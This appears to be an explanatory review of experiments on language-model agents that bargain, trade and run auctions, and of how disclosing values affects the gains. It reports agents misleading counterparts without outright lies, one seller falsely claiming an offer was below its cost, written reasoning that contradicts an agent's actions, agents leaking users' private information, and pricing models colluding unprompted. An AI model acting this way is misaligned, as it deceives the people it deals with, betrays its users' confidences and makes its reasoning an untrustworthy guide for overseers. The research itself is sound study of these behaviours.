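In the third market, two agents swapped goods. For example, the first might have two bags of rice and one of beans, and value rice at 45 a bag and beans at 55. The second might have one bag of rice and two of beans, and value rice at 95 and beans at 5, so each wants what the other has more of.

| Trade | First agent gains | Second agent gains | Total |
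|---|---|---|---|
| One bag of rice for one of beans | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Two bags of rice for two of beans | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| One bag of rice for two of beans | 65 | 85 | 150 |

If the first agent knows only that the second agent prefers rice, the second trade looks like a natural offer. If it knows the exact values, it can see that the second agent would still gain from the third trade, which is much better for the first agent but worse for the pair. In one market that Erdogan and colleagues describe, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 made these three kinds of trade in turn, realising 50% of the possible gain with the least information, 100% with rankings and 75% with exact values.

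Across 90 markets, giving agents exact values instead of only rankings reduced GPT-6 Sol's gains from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%. It raised Claude Sonnet 5's gains from 72.1% to 85.6%, and those of the smaller GPT-6 Luna from 68.9% to 79.0%. Sonnet and Luna had been missing good trades, so they had more to gain from the extra detail. Sol had already been finding nearly all of them, and it used the detail to bargain harder. In markets that gave the second agent more scope for this, Sol made 1.5 counteroffers per negotiation that raised its own gain but lowered the pair's combined gain, up from 0.63. The second agent gained 11.1 percentage points and the first lost 22.5.

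With ten kinds of goods, finding a good trade was much more difficult, and nine of the ten models did better with exact values. Erdogan and colleagues also tested a mediator, a third copy of the model that proposed a trade to maximise the total gain. Both agents could accept or refuse the trade. The mediator had no reason to exploit the exact values, and with them it got close to the maximum. Agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with rankings than with exact values.

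Erdogan and colleagues also paired different models with each other. In the auctions, all six pairings they tried lost between 4.9 and 14.6 percentage points with full information, so the harm doesn't depend on a model facing its own copies. But they ran the models only at low reasoning effort, and didn't measure how much a model's behaviour varies across repeated runs of the same market. The instructions may also have contributed to the hard bargaining. In the goods test, for example, the researchers told agents not to accept an offer merely because it was profitable.

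Some agents have traded well without any disclosure. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the buyer's knowledge of demand stayed private, yet the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains. They took about three rounds, when in theory they needed little more than one, so the hidden information may have slowed them down. If delay sharply reduced the value of a deal, they lost between a fifth and a third of the possible gains.

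Anthropic ran Project Deal for a week in December 2025. About seventy people told Claude agents what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices, and the agents then negotiated on their own. They closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000, and the owners exchanged the goods. Liang and Xu report that more capable agents sold for higher prices and bought for lower ones than weaker agents did. This suggests that an owner with a weaker agent might lose more if the other side could also see her price limit, but Project Deal did not test that.

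### Honesty, bluffing and leaks

The slips of paper didn't allow discussion, but most bargaining agents can write whatever they like. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap, with up to six rounds of simultaneous offers and messages. Each model took part in 320 negotiations, and there was always a profitable price. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results show the pattern most clearly.

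| Who knew both limits | Buyer's share of the gain | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 52% | 48% |
| Seller only | 70% | 29% |
| Buyer only | 32% | 68% |
| Neither | 53% | 47% |

In all five models, the agent that knew less got more, though the margin was smaller in some. The uninformed agents opened with ambitious offers, and the informed ones moved towards those offers. This recalls Schelling's idea that ignorance can protect the person who has it.

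That protection may not last once developers train models to bargain. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. When the trained buyer knew both sides' price limits and the seller didn't, the price fell by about 45% of the available gain. In one version, trained sellers on average charged more than the buyer's limit, so the buyers lost money. Training one model to play both roles reduced total gains in some conditions because the model closed fewer deals.

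GPT-5.2, one of the five models tested, was the only judge of the agents' honesty. It rated them from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness, with a 2 for keeping quiet without lying. Agents that knew the other side's limit averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, so they typically misled the other side without telling an outright lie. Each of the five models scored somewhat higher when neither side knew the other's limit, so the extra knowledge did not make agents more candid. Training for profit reduced the score further, by up to 0.72 points for the seller.

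Erdogan and colleagues reproduce a negotiation in which access to an agent's reasoning would probably have saved the deal. A seller with a cost of 22.4 received an offer of 25. It noted in its private reasoning that this would give it a profit of 2.6, but told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer could have paid up to 26.6. It concluded that the seller's cost was probably above 25 and made a final offer of 26, which the seller also rejected.

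Their bargaining tests also show that such text can be a poor guide to what an agent will do. In 13 negotiations Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would have cost it money, and in 11 of them its written explanation recommended refusing.

Agents also reveal secrets when no one can inspect their instructions. In 2024 Yijia Shao and colleagues tested models on everyday tasks that involved access to private information, such as writing a message on a user's behalf. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. In 2025 Kung-Hsiang Huang and colleagues at Salesforce reported that agents doing business tasks almost never protected confidential information unless prompted to, and that such prompts often made them worse at the tasks. Newer models may leak less. Still, Ana might not need access to Ben's system prompt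 if his agent would reveal his limit when she asked.

### Why visible strategies and visible values had different effects

In Glass's game, a reader learned how the other player would treat it and could reward good treatment. Sharing also created value, so both players had an interest in making it happen. In Erdogan's auctions, a seller learned how much a buyer could afford, which mainly showed it how high a price it could push for. Once the right buyer meets the right seller, the total gain from a sale is fixed, and each side can use further knowledge only to claim more of that gain. Knowing exact values did help when the agents still had to discover a good trade, as with ten kinds of goods.

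The experiments also differ in that Glass's documents were binding, whereas the market agents could still demand whatever they liked after learning the limits. We therefore can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the kind of information and how much from commitment. Binding programs might make exact values safe to disclose in a market too, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's model. Inspecting plans might also have saved some of the auction sales, since a seller who knew the buyer would bid 50 would have no reason to ask for 70. It is less clear what would happen if the buyer could also foresee the seller's reply.

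A good result for the agents may be bad for everyone else. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms that could see one another's past prices. The models soon settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude.

### Arrangements these experiments leave out

The market experiments cover bargaining and one kind of auction, but not the kind used in public purchasing, where several firms bid for one contract. The leak tests are relevant to privacy norms, but they measure what an agent tells others, not how people or agents would behave if others could see their private information directly.

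None of the experiments described here involves a secret ballot or a trade secret, though both would be fairly easy to study on a small scale. Researchers could give a vote buyer a copy of a voter's agent, let the voter give the original one last private instruction, and measure how often the copy still predicted the vote. They could also let one agent examine another's invention, delete the first agent's record of it if the two failed to agree, and check whether that agent's later work still drew on what it had seen.
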